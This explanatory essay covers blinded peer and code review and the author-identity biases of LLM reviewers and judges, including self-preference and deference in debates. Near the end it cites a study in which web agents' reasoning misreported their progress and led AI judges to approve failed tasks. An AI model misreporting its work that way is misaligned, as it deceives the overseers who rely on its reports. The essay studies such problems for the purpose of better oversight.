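Students still benefited at Cosyne, because they were competing for a limited number of places. If the conference had used only the scores from reviewers who saw names, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to get in than non-students, after allowing for institution, gender and subfield. With only the blind scores, the gap would have been one point. The effect on institutions depended on how selective the conference was. Cosyne accepted about 60% of submissions that year, and at that rate blinding hardly changed the gap between top-20 and lower-ranked institutions. At an acceptance rate of 30%, blinding would have cut the gap from 17 points to 7. Uchida found no significant effect on the gap between men and women, but the estimates were imprecise.

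Five years later, Uchida checked what had happened to every submission. About 55% had been published, and the average paper had 26 citations. Submissions that ranked ten percentiles higher in the reviewers' scores ranked, on average, 2.6 percentiles higher in citations, whether or not the reviewers had seen names. For publication, weighted by the journal's standing, the increase was 2.2 percentiles for blind scores and 1.8 for non-blind scores, a difference that was not significant. Uchida could rule out that blind review selected papers with more than five fewer citations on average. That is about a fifth of the average, so a modest loss is still possible.

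The reviewers who saw names did no better at predicting citations, even though there were two reasons to expect that they would. Reviewers had only two pages to read, and a name adds more when the reading is less precise, as in the reputation example. Scientists may also cite well-known colleagues partly because they are well known, so seeing names could help a reviewer predict citations.

Uchida also checked several other explanations. Papers just above and just below the cut-off were cited about equally often, so acceptance itself doesn't seem to have brought more citations. The results don't seem to depend on blind reviewers finding the authors online, since they were similar for the 83% of submissions that weren't available there. Blind reviewers also wrote comments of about the same length as other reviewers, so they don't seem to have tried less hard.

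### What reviewers do with a name

Suppose two submissions have exactly the same content, but a student wrote one and a professor wrote the other. Uchida distinguishes four reasons why a reviewer who sees the names might give the student a lower score:

- Accurate inference: students' papers with this content really do turn out worse, and the reviewer allows for that.
- Mistaken beliefs: the reviewer expects a larger difference in quality than there is.
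- Other aims: the reviewer wants something besides a good paper, such as an entertaining talk.
- A remainder, which includes plain preference for one group over another.

Blinding removes all four influences at once, so its effect on quality depends on how large each one is. The conference will choose worse papers without accurate inference, but better ones without mistaken beliefs or plain preference. Losing the reviewers' other aims matters only if the organisers share them, and that loss wouldn't show up in citation counts.

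To estimate the four parts, Uchida ran a second experiment at the same conference in 2024. Reviewers who saw names predicted each paper's citations and publication five years ahead. They also rated how engaging the talk would be and how much the author and the conference would benefit from it. Uchida compared these answers with the scores to see how much weight reviewers gave each consideration. For example, an extra point for an engaging talk, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with a score 0.69 points higher.

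Uchida then needed to compare papers with equally good content, and used the blind scores from the first experiment to measure it. A single blind score is a noisy measure because it depends on who happened to read the paper, but each paper had two, and Uchida used each to correct for the noise in the other. For papers with equal content, the gap in scores between two groups is then

gap = a × (real difference in quality) + a × (believed difference − real difference) + b × (difference in other aims) + remainder,

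where a and b are the weights that reviewers gave to quality and to their other aims. In practice, quality and the other aims each combine several measures with separate weights. The next table gives Uchida's estimates, along with the part of each gap due to the content itself. A negative number means that the factor lowered the scores of students or of applicants from lower-ranked institutions.

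| Source of the gap | Students compared with non-students | Lower-ranked institutions compared with the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the submission | −0.17 | −0.54 |
| Accurate inference | +0.08 | about 0 |
| Mistaken beliefs | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Other aims | −0.33 | +0.25 |
| Remainder | +0.10 | −0.49 |
| Total | −0.45 | −0.73 |

Reviewers expected students' papers to receive about five fewer citations than equally good papers by other people. The actual difference was about half a citation, and the students' papers were eight percentage points more likely to be published. Accurate predictions would therefore have raised students' scores slightly. The largest part of the students' disadvantage came from reviewers' other aims, mainly because reviewers expected students to give less engaging talks.

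For institutions, most of the gap came from the content, and none of the reasons Uchida measured explains the rest. Uchida calls the remainder consistent with animus or a preference for top-ranked institutions, but nobody measured such a preference directly, and the remainder would include any aim the survey left out. The remainder is also not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates for mistaken beliefs are uncertain too, and they rely on the assumption that reviewers formed their expectations in much the same way in 2024 as in 2019.

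Once reviewers at Cosyne had read the two-page summary, the authors' names were little help in predicting how good the paper would turn out to be, so blinding did not noticeably lower quality. Blinding could lower quality at a conference where experienced authors' papers reliably turned out better than their summaries suggested.

### How much of the difference is noise

The field study in *Blinded versus unblinded review* used a similar design with 530 submissions to another academic conference. According to INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, the researchers recruited over 100 reviewers and randomly assigned half to see authors' names and half not to. At least three reviewers from each group rated each submission. Only 40% of the submissions top-rated by one group were also top-rated by the other.

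Two panels would disagree even if both worked under the same rule, and Uchida's data give a rough idea of how much. At Cosyne, when two reviewers both knew the authors' names, their scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.26. The average scores of two separate panels of three such reviewers would then have a correlation of 3 × 0.26/(1 + 2 × 0.26), or about 0.51. If scores are roughly normally distributed and each panel picks its top fifth, the two lists will share about 44% of their papers, compared with 20% if both panels picked at random. An overlap of 40% is therefore close to what one might see without any change in the rule, and does not by itself show that names have a large effect.

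Uchida reached a similar conclusion by a different method. If Cosyne had used only the blind scores instead of only the non-blind ones, 30% of the accepted papers would have been different. About 25 of those 30 percentage points were due to chance in which reviewer read which paper.

Timothy Pleskac, who led the other study, told INFORMS that variation between reviewers was "by far the strongest effect" the team saw. He suggested using a lottery to choose among the best submissions. Adding reviewers would probably do more to make decisions dependable than changing what reviewers see.

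It is unclear whether blinding makes reviewers disagree more. Information Matters reports that it did at the computer science conference. At Cosyne, the correlation between two blind reviewers was 0.23, which is not significantly different from 0.26. Greater disagreement wouldn't necessarily be a bad sign, because two reviewers who are both impressed by a famous name will tend to agree whatever the quality of the paper.

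The two conferences also differed in which authors benefited when reviewers saw their names. In *Blinded versus unblinded review*, reviewers who saw names favoured submissions with senior coauthors, but also those with PhD students as first authors. They rated submissions with Asian first authors lower than those with white first authors. Male first authors did slightly better under both systems, and the difference was larger under blind review, where names can't have been the cause. Organisers therefore can't assume that blinding will help the same people it helped at Cosyne.

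The study casts some doubt on the idea that reviewers can tell from a name who will give a good talk. Among the accepted talks, neither the authors' characteristics nor the reviewers' ratings predicted a talk's quality, how many questions it received or how many people attended. The study was in a different field and nobody could observe the rejected talks, so it doesn't prove that the Cosyne reviewers were wrong about students, but it doesn't support their reason for marking students down either.

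The researchers still recommended anonymous review, with adjustments. In an earlier version of *Blinded versus unblinded review*, they acknowledged that anonymity may prevent reviewers from making allowances for authors from under-represented groups. A hiring experiment suggests that this can matter. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Resumes*, Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon studied a programme in which the French public employment service sent some firms résumés with names and others résumés without. Firms that received anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

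Part of the explanation is that the firms had volunteered for the programme, and employers already inclined to treat minority candidates well may have been more willing to join. The other part is that these employers discounted negative signals when they knew that a candidate belonged to a minority. For example, an employer might be more forgiving about a gap in somebody's work history if discrimination could have caused it. Without the name, the employer has no reason to interpret the gap differently and counts it against the candidate.

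### Anonymous code review at Google

An author's identity is harder to hide in code review than in conference review, because code reviewers usually work with the author, while conference reviewers often judge work by people they have never met. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues tested anonymous code review at Google. In early 2019, they built a browser extension that removed authors' names from the company's code review tool and its notification emails. Three hundred engineers used it for 5,217 reviews, while a control group of 95 reported on 1,935 reviews with the names visible.

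After approving a change, each engineer who used the extension said whether they knew who had written it. In ordinary reviews, they named the right person 77% of the time, were unsure 21% and guessed wrong 2%. Google also has readability reviews, in which an engineer certified in a programming language checks that a change follows the company's style and best practices. The company assigns these reviewers at random from a queue that may contain hundreds of people. Readability reviewers guessed the author correctly in 5% of cases.

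Both figures differ a good deal from the 53% to 79% success rates that Largent and Snodgrass found for blinding at journals. How well blinding works seems to depend heavily on how the organisation chooses its reviewers. The engineers at Google mostly recognised authors from the part of the codebase they were changing or from the nature of the change, which no extension can hide without hiding the work itself. The next most common reason was that the author and reviewer had been in contact, often because the author had asked for the review.

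Reviewing time rose during the study, from about 3.5 to 4.4 minutes per change with the extension and from 4.1 to 4.5 without it. After adjusting for factors such as the size of the change, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. However, 36% of the engineers who used the extension thought it had slowed them down. The researchers measured quality by how often engineers later rolled back a change, meaning they undid it after it had gone into the codebase. Rollbacks were no more common for changes approved with the extension than for changes the same engineers had approved just before or after the study.

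These results show that hiding names did little harm, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of not knowing the author, because most reviewers did know. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also did not test whether hiding names reduced bias, which they thought would need a larger study. The best evidence of a benefit is the reviewers' own reports. Of the 198 who described the main benefit, a third said they had reviewed more thoroughly because they could not rely on the author's expertise.

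Even imperfect blinding might help. On the blog a3nm, a researcher defends "lightweight" double-blind review, in which authors leave their names off the paper but may still post it online. The blogger admits that seeing a familiar name immediately affects their expectations, and prefers not to see it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who is 95% sure of the author's identity may still behave differently because of the remaining doubt, but their experiment didn't test this hypothesis. There is some evidence that partial measures work. In *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*, Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023) found that encouraging authors to anonymise their papers can reduce bias in favour of prestigious authors, even when anonymising is optional.

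The extension had a button that revealed the author, and reviewers pressed it in just under 1% of reviews. Their explanations show when a name is useful:

- Ten of the 53 explanations mentioned missing context, such as the reason for the change.
- Seven reviewers needed to know whether the author had permission to make it. In one case, the author had added themselves to the list of people who control part of the codebase, and the extension had hidden the name being added.
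- Six wanted to contact the author.

When the researchers asked about drawbacks at the end of the study, missing context was again the most common answer, followed by difficulty having a quick conversation outside the review tool.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues made three recommendations for organisations that want to try anonymous code review. Reviewers should have a "break-the-glass" option to reveal the author's name when they need it. The tool should show the author's time zone from the start, so that reviewers can decide when to do the review. It should reveal the name automatically after approval, so that engineers can keep up with their colleagues' work.

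Reviewers can be given a fact they need, such as the author's time zone, without the author's name. The same approach would work for most of the other reasons reviewers have for wanting the name. At the online shop, the access system could check whether the author may edit a file and show the reviewer only the result. The author could explain the purpose of the change in its description, and the review tool could carry anonymous messages. However, each extra fact narrows down who the author might be, and if only one team member is in Tokyo, showing the time zone identifies that person.

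### What a blinded reviewer cannot check

Some checks depend on knowing who the author is. Suppose a submission describes a method much like one that a researcher named Lee has already published. If Lee wrote the submission, Lee may be legitimately extending the earlier work or trying to publish the same result twice. If somebody else wrote it, they may have copied Lee or reached the same idea independently. A blinded reviewer can compare the two papers and say how much is new, but can't tell which of these has happened.

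Authors can make the problem worse by trying to stay anonymous. If they leave out their own earlier paper, a reviewer who doesn't know about that paper may give the new one credit for an old idea.

The usual remedy is for authors to cite their own work in the third person. Lee would write "Lee showed that the method converges" instead of "In our earlier work, we showed that the method converges". The reviewer can then find the earlier paper and judge what the new one adds. This wording also removes an obvious clue to the author's identity. Largent and Snodgrass describe a study of six psychology journals in which 36% of reviewers correctly identified an author. The figure fell to 26% after the researchers excluded cases with avoidable slips, such as a title page left in place or a phrase like "in our earlier work".

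Third-person citation can't always hide who wrote a paper, since a paper that cites one laboratory 15 times probably comes from that laboratory. Authors may also want reviewers to know which earlier work is theirs. In a 1978 experiment that Largent and Snodgrass recount, reviewers rated a paper as more innovative and more publishable when its fictitious author cited their own earlier work. Third-person citation also doesn't help with Lee's unpublished manuscript, because the reviewer can't look it up. Lee could supply a copy without a name on it, and the editor could confirm who wrote it.

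The editor can handle the rest of the overlap problem. The reviewer reports that the submission resembles Lee's paper and says what is new. The editor, who knows whether Lee wrote both, decides whether to treat the submission as an extension, a duplicate or possible plagiarism. The software check that Ballantyne and Celniker suggest may miss an idea that has been reworded.

Hiding the author's name makes conflicts of interest harder to handle, because a reviewer can't declare that the author is a former student or a business partner without knowing who the author is. These conflicts can still affect a blind review. The reviewers with the strongest conflicts are often the most likely to recognise the work, because they have heard the author talk about it or are working on the same problem. At Google, close colleagues usually guessed the author, while randomly assigned reviewers rarely did.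 The editor should therefore check for conflicts before assigning a paper, using names and a list of recent collaborators, and reviewers who think they recognise the author should say so. Ballantyne and Celniker would allow the editor to check after the blind verdict, but by then a conflicted reviewer may already have influenced it.

A name can also help a reviewer judge whether the author can do the work. Largent and Snodgrass report the argument that affiliation with a known laboratory reassures reviewers that the researchers did the experiment and could carry out a difficult technique. For a finished paper, the raw data or a calibration record would be better evidence, since well-known laboratories make mistakes too. Reviewers have even less need for the name when judging a finished code change, because they can run the code.

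A proposal for future work has no results to inspect, so somebody has to look at the team's skills and equipment. An excellent plan to build a new instrument may still fail because nobody on the team has built one before. NASA asks for information about skills and equipment in a separate document. A code change can also depend on its author, for example when it is safe only if they return next week to finish the job. The reviewer can point this out, and a manager who knows the author can decide whether to rely on them.

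All these remedies give more responsibility to an editor or manager who sees the names and may be biased by them. One safeguard is to ask that person narrow questions, such as whether the author has published the result before or whether the team has the equipment it needs. They can then stop a proposal for a stated reason, but they can't raise its score because they admire the author.

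## Telling an AI reviewer who or what made the work

Testing how an author's identity affects an AI reviewer takes much less effort than running a conference with and without blinding. Researchers can submit the same paper many times, change only the line that identifies the author, and compare the scores. That line might give a person's name, university and publication record, or it might identify the author as a particular model or as the reviewer itself.

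### Names, universities and publication records

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference that had accepted half of them and rejected the other half. The models reviewed each paper with the author's affiliation given as each of eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones. On the accepted papers, GPT-4o mini gave the same paper a higher score under the highly ranked university in 15% of comparisons and a lower score in 6%. The rest were ties. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the figures were 25% and 7%. The author's gender had smaller effects, and their direction varied by model. Every model tended to score a paper higher when its author was described as having 100 publications at top venues than when the author was described as having none.

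A reviewer's stated score can hide part of the effect. Before a language model outputs a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. Suppose it gives a paper a 70% chance of a 6 and a 30% chance of a 7 when the paper is listed under one university, but 60% and 40% under another. If it always outputs the most likely score, it will state a 6 both times, even though the probability-weighted average rises from 6.3 to 6.4. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call the stated score the hard rating and the weighted average the soft rating. For Ministral 8B, a small open model, hard ratings tied in 94% of comparisons on accepted papers, and the highly ranked university won only 4.3%. In soft ratings it won 68.6% and lost 26.6%.

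Even a difference of 0.01 counts as a win in those percentages, so they show that the effect is consistent, not that it is large. They also show that identical stated scores are weak evidence that a reviewer ignored the name.

Even so, a university's name changed some decisions. When papers listed a highly ranked university, the model QwQ 32B moved 21.4% of those the conference had rejected above the acceptance threshold, compared with 17.5% when they listed a lower-ranked one. It moved 3.2% of the accepted papers below the threshold, compared with 7.9% for the lower-ranked university. If the conference's decisions were right, the better name caused more false approvals and fewer false rejections. It made the reviewer more lenient, but not clearly better or worse at telling good papers from bad.

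Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, compared how an author's name and a paper's content affect AI ratings. They first gave 1,220 economics papers to four models without any names. The models' ratings fell steadily with the rank of the journal that had published the paper, so the models could judge something about quality from the text alone. They then attached different names and universities to 330 of the papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-4o mini rated a paper 0.39 points higher when it appeared to come from a leading male economist. That was more than the difference between its ratings of papers from the top 25 journals and papers from journals ranked 51 to 75. Leading female economists got a smaller boost, and invented names got none. Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't favour famous economists, but all four models favoured MIT and Harvard.

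Like the earlier test with "expert" labels, this doesn't show that the models gave names too much weight. The comparison with journals is weak evidence that they did, because a model that has read the whole paper should have limited use for a name. But famous economists may well write better papers than the average author in a top-25 journal.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Prestige over merit* that GPT-4o mini recommended rejection less often when it saw any author than when it saw none. The difference was 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rejection rate. All ten papers in that experiment had appeared in *PNAS*, a leading journal, so the model was probably making fewer false rejections. Without any bad papers, the experiment can't show how many false approvals the same leniency would cause. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of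 large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, also found that models scored abstracts differently when shown invented CVs or famous names.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found no effect of affiliation. Two open models reviewed 165 papers, shown with no affiliation, a prestigious one or an obscure invented one. Average scores differed by less than 0.1 on a 10-point scale, and the models found planted errors about equally often. But the models hardly responded to quality either. When they read only the text, their average scores for clear rejections, borderline papers and clear acceptances were all between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Because the models gave nearly everything about a 7, their similar scores across affiliations are weak evidence that they are unbiased.

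### Instructions to be fair, and newer models

There is little good evidence that leaving the name in and telling an AI reviewer to ignore it works. Howell and colleagues cite earlier research in which fairness instructions often reduced bias only superficially and stopped working in realistic settings. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) reports a test of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended papers after seeing titles and abstracts. Changing only the signs of authority, such as the institution or the journal, changed 39.2% of recommendations. Mild instructions to disregard authority backfired on the most advanced models. Overall, instructions reduced mentions of authority in the answers faster than they reduced its influence on the choices.

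Instructions about how to examine the work may be more useful. In Alharbi's experiment, telling the models to cross-check the paper's claims raised the share of planted errors they found from 12.1% to 22.2%, which is still low.

Most of these audits used models that are now old. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested three recent ones in October 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They rated the writing in four of Popov's own texts from 0 to 10, and only the filename changed. On average, a file "from Chen" scored at most 0.05 points lower than the same file "from Sergey". But Gemini scored Chen's file 0.24 points higher on a sample exam answer and 0.35 points lower on a book extract, and these differences largely cancelled out in its average. Subtracting the average bias from every score would therefore leave both errors almost unchanged, whereas removing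 the name would eliminate both.

The bias also depended on how the model received the text. In one exploratory check with Claude, a label raised the score when the text was in the prompt but lowered it slightly when the model opened the text as an uploaded file. Popov did not test universities or publication records, so the evidence on those still comes from older models.

### When the label names a model

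For the shop's reviewing agent, the author is more likely to be a model than a professor. Researchers use the term self-preference for a model's tendency to rate its own output more highly than it deserves. If a model gives its own work higher scores than other work, there are several possible reasons:

- Its work may really be better.
- It may like work written in its own style.
- It may respond to a label saying that the work is its own.

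Hiding the label removes only the label's effect, so a model may still prefer work in its own style. To measure the label's effect, researchers keep the work the same and change the source stated in the prompt. To look for a preference for style, they hide the label and check whether the model rates its own work higher than expected from other reviewers' scores.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept style from affecting the ratings by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times. The models then rated their own and one another's selections on a scale from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other model also ranked Kimi's among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality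 of the selections and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied, the average self-preference was close to zero.

They then added labels to pairs of selections that a judge had rated about equally. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, and those labelled "another language model" about 4.5. It made almost no difference whether the label was true. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised its scores for work labelled as its own, GPT-5.5 mainly lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did both.

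In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered scores for feasibility. Telling an agent that it is reviewing its own code could therefore make it more generous on one question and harsher on another.

Popov's second experiment used 90 texts written by models, so style could matter again. The next table shows the results in points out of 10. The first column of figures compares the scores each reviewer gave to texts by its own model family, under a neutral filename, with the scores expected from its strictness and the other reviewers' scores.

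| Reviewer | Own family's text, no author label | Own family's label instead of a rival's, on its own text | Model label instead of a human name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 | −0.13 |

GPT and Gemini favoured their own family's writing even without a label, and Claude marked its own down. The labels had much smaller effects. This is compatible with the story experiment, which removed style on purpose. A filename such as "from ChatGPT" is also a weaker cue than the words "your own selection", because the reviewer has to recognise the name as its own.

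Earlier studies probably exaggerated self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-examines four well-known studies, using comparable outputs from other models as a control. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference came from the reviewers' uncertainty about which answer was better. A reviewer that can't solve a problem may approve a wrong answer no matter who wrote it, and when the answer is its own, the mistake looks like self-preference.

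### How much of the bias anonymity removes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, measured how much self-preference remains after the names are gone. They work at the payments company Visa, and asked five models to explain which kinds of merchant carry more risk of fraud and disputed payments. Each model then scored all five explanations out of 10, first with the models' names and then with labels such as "Expert 4". If S(i, j) is the score that reviewer i gives to model j's work, the formula is

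bias(i, j) = S(i, j) − the average of S(k, j) over every reviewer k except i.

The average leaves out reviewer i because including its own score would pull the average towards that score and, with five reviewers, make every bias look a fifth smaller. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own explanation 9.34 when it saw the names. The other four reviewers gave that explanation 8.57 on average, so Gemini's bias towards itself was +0.77.

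| Model | Bias towards its own work, named | Bias towards its own work, anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 | +0.56 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 | +0.60 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.31 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 | −0.30 |

Hiding the names reduced the bias by 25.8% on average and never changed its direction. The remaining bias may reflect general generosity rather than a model's preference for its own style, because the formula picks up both. Gemini and Grok, for example, also scored several other models' work generously. Subtracting a reviewer's average bias towards other models' work would give a better measure of self-preference. Each model wrote only one set of explanations, so the exact figures may not carry over to other work.

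The other reviewers' average can also be wrong. Twenty-six payments experts scored the same explanations without knowing which model wrote them, and the models' scores were on average 0.46 points higher than the experts'. GPT-5.1 seemed to score its own work too low when compared with the other models' scores, but its score was within 0.01 of the experts' average.

An engineer worried about the remaining bias can choose a reviewer from a different model family. That reviewer will have its own preferences, but there is little sign that models favour machine-written work in general. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports that reviews written entirely by models were not especially kinder to papers written with a model's help than to other papers. In Popov's experiment, all three reviewers slightly preferred a human name.

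### Removing names from debates between models

In some systems, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. The prompt usually labels each answer as the model's own or a peer's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied the effect of removing these labels and listing the answers in random order.

They looked at cases where two models disagreed. Conformity is how often a model switches to its peer's answer, and obstinacy is how often it keeps its own. In their mathematical model of debate,

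conformity − obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] / T.

In this formula, b is the model's prior belief in each answer, w is the extra weight it gives an answer because of its source, and T is its total belief after the update. Without names, the model can't treat the two sources differently, so the w terms cancel and only belief matters. The change in the gap when the names are removed therefore measures the effect of identity.

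When Qwen2.5-32B answered medical questions, conformity exceeded obstinacy by 0.608 with the names visible and by 0.024 without them. Across five models and four sets of questions, the names made models defer to their peers in 18 of 20 cases. All five models are small or old by current standards. In the story experiment, by contrast, most models favoured work labelled as their own. The direction of the bias seems to depend on whether a model is scoring finished work or revising an answer after a disagreement.

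Removing the names left accuracy largely unchanged. If two copies of the same model disagree and swap answers, the group has as many right answers as before. But anonymity made individual models harder to mislead. Qwen2.5-32B abandoned a correct answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, while it corrected a wrong answer with a peer's help only 14.9% less often.

Choi and colleagues accept that identity can be useful when it reflects real differences in expertise. To test this, they told one model to act as a doctor and another as a general assistant. Anonymity reduced deference to both by a third. But the "doctor" was no more accurate than the assistant, so the test couldn't show what is lost when a real expert is anonymous.

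### Using a proposer's track record

A model's past error rate is better evidence than a title or a famous name. Pataranutaporn and colleagues include a simple model of an editor's decision that explains why. The editor chooses a pass mark to minimise

c₁ × π × P(reject a good paper) + c₂ × (1 − π) × P(accept a bad paper),

where π is the share of submissions that are good, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of a false rejection and a false approval. The best pass mark depends on π, and a track record is an estimate of π for one proposer.

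A small example can test the earlier idea of using an author's record outside the review, to send an unreliable author's changes to two reviewers. Suppose models A and B each write 1,000 changes for the online shop. In the past, 2% of A's changes and 20% of B's had a serious defect. One blind check catches 70% of bad changes and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. A change that gets two checks must pass both, and we assume for now that the checks' errors are independent.

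Now suppose a reviewer sees the records and sensibly becomes more lenient with A and stricter with B, rejecting only 1% of A's good changes and 15% of B's. If the reviewer is no better than before at telling good changes from bad, the threshold model used earlier for fingerprint examiners implies that the reviewer catches 44% of A's bad changes and 87% of B's.

The last column of the next table shows what happens if an update has raised A's defect rate to 20% and nobody has noticed.

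| Rule | Checks | Good changes rejected | Bad changes approved | Bad changes approved if A has got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blind check each | 2,000 | 89 | 66 | 120 |
| One check each, reviewer sees the records | 2,000 | 130 | 37 | 138 |
| Second blind check for a random half | 3,000 | 131 | 43 | 78 |
| Second blind check for B only | 3,000 | 127 | 24 | 78 |
| Two blind checks each | 4,000 | 174 | 20 | 36 |

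Showing the reviewer the records cuts false approvals from 66 to 37 without any extra checks, which is a good argument for disclosure. Giving B a second blind check cuts them further, to 24, but takes 1,000 more checks. Using those checks on B works much better than spreading them at random, and nearly as well as checking everything twice.

The two ways of using the records differ most when A's record is out of date. The informed reviewer then lets through more bad changes than a reviewer that never saw the records, because it has relaxed its standard for A at the wrong time. Under the extra-check rule, A's changes still get one full check, and the rule does only as well as random checks.

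The extra check helps less if both checks miss the same defects. If the second catches only a third of the bad changes that the first missed, the rule lets through 46 bad changes instead of 24, which is more than the informed reviewer does. The second check should therefore use a different model family or a different method, such as running extra tests. The reviewer should also not be told that it is a second check, since that would reveal that the change came from the less reliable model.

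If checks are expensive, the operator can instead set a higher pass mark for B. This combines the record with a blind score, as the editor did in the reputation example, and could match the informed reviewer's error rates while keeping the record out of the review. It has the same weakness when the record is out of date, but the operator can correct the pass mark as soon as somebody notices.

Unequal checking also distorts the records. In the example, one check finds 14 of A's 20 defects, while two checks find 182 of B's 200. B would appear 13 times as error-prone as A, although the true ratio is 10. To correct for this, the operator can examine a random sample of both models' changes with the same thoroughness and record defects that appear after release.

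New models should start with the larger number of checks, because a short record is weak evidence of how reliable they are. A model that makes a serious mistake in 14% of its changes has about a 5% chance of making none in its first 20.

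## Showing the reviewer the proposer's reasoning

A reviewer can usually judge a code change without knowing who wrote it, but judging it without knowing its purpose is much harder. The reviewer therefore needs some of the proposer's reasoning. But the message that explains the purpose often also includes an argument for approving the change and a report of how well the work went.

### Why reviewers need some of it

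Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied code review at Microsoft. They observed and interviewed 17 people, classified 570 review comments and surveyed 873 programmers. People said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only about one comment in eight concerned a defect, and most of those defects were simple slips.

The interviews suggested that this was because reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. One senior developer said the hardest part was "understanding the reason of the change". In the survey, programmers said that finding defects required more understanding than any other goal of code review.

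Some reviewers found the author's description of the change too thin, or said that authors described one change and made several. Familiarity with the code seemed to help more than the description did. Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that people who knew the files gave different feedback, mainly in that it was deeper. So these reviewers mostly lacked the purpose of the change and knowledge of the surrounding code, and they could get both without seeing the author's argument that the change is correct.

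AI reviewers can also struggle without an explanation of what the proposer was trying to do. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested nine models as judges of web agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on websites, such as shopping. The judges normally saw the agent's actions, screenshots of the pages and its step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning, many judges recognised fewer of the real successes, and for o4-mini the share fell by about 13 percentage points. The researchers think the judges misread some actions without the reasoning. This is plausible, since a click on a menu may mean little to someone who doesn't know what the agent was looking for. The study also found that judges approved more failed attempts when the reasoning misreported the agent's progress.

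### Four things called reasoning

The next table separates the kinds of information that people tend to lump together as the proposer's reasoning.

| Information | What a reviewer can't do without it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and constraints of the task | Tell whether the work solves the right problem | The proposer may restate the task to fit the solution |
| Rationale written for the reviewer | See why the proposer chose an odd-looking method | It presents the case for approval and draws attention to the points in its favour |
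| Reasoning trace | See doubts, rejected options and shortcuts that the proposer never reported | It may omit what drove the decision, and fluent reasoning can make a wrong answer look right |
| Claims about what the proposer did and how sure it is | Know which checks the proposer says it ran, and which it skipped | The claims may be false, or true but beside the point |

The purpose is the safest of these to show the reviewer, because someone other than the proposer can write it.

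Claims about actions and claims about confidence need different checks. A reviewer can use the log to check whether an agent ran the tests, but to judge whether "95% sure" is accurate, the reviewer needs to know how often the agent has been right when it said so before. If 150 of the agent's last 200 changes marked "95% sure" turned out to be sound, the reviewer should read the phrase as 75%.

### Explanations can win acceptance without improving judgement

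*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people decide when to follow an AI's advice. It used three sets of tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the people it advised. People did better with the AI's help, but explanations didn't improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

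In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), one kind of explanation seemed to have a similar effect. Participants who saw it followed 83.8% of correct recommendations, compared with 81.6% across all groups, and overrode 29.1% of incorrect ones, compared with 35.1%. These differences are small, and the two effects partly cancel out.

Explanations can raise overall accuracy even if nobody gets better at spotting mistakes. Suppose an AI that gives yes-or-no advice is right 90% of the time, and explanations persuade people to accept ten more of every 100 recommendations, regardless of quality. About nine of those ten decisions change from wrong to correct, and one changes from correct to wrong. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found in an experiment that explanations raised accuracy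 from 68% to 74% and increased trust, but the effect depended on whether the AI's recommendation was correct. To learn whether a rationale helps a reviewer, an engineer should therefore look at good and bad proposals separately.

Explanations don't always increase acceptance. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found no evidence that people followed an AI more often when its advice came with an explanation. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users welcomed and looked at explanations, but their acceptance rates and confidence didn't change significantly. The researchers suggest that users treated the explanations as reassurance rather than examining them as evidence. A review article, *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), cites a study in which explanations reduced over-reliance in some situations. That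 study analysed those situations in terms of costs and benefits.

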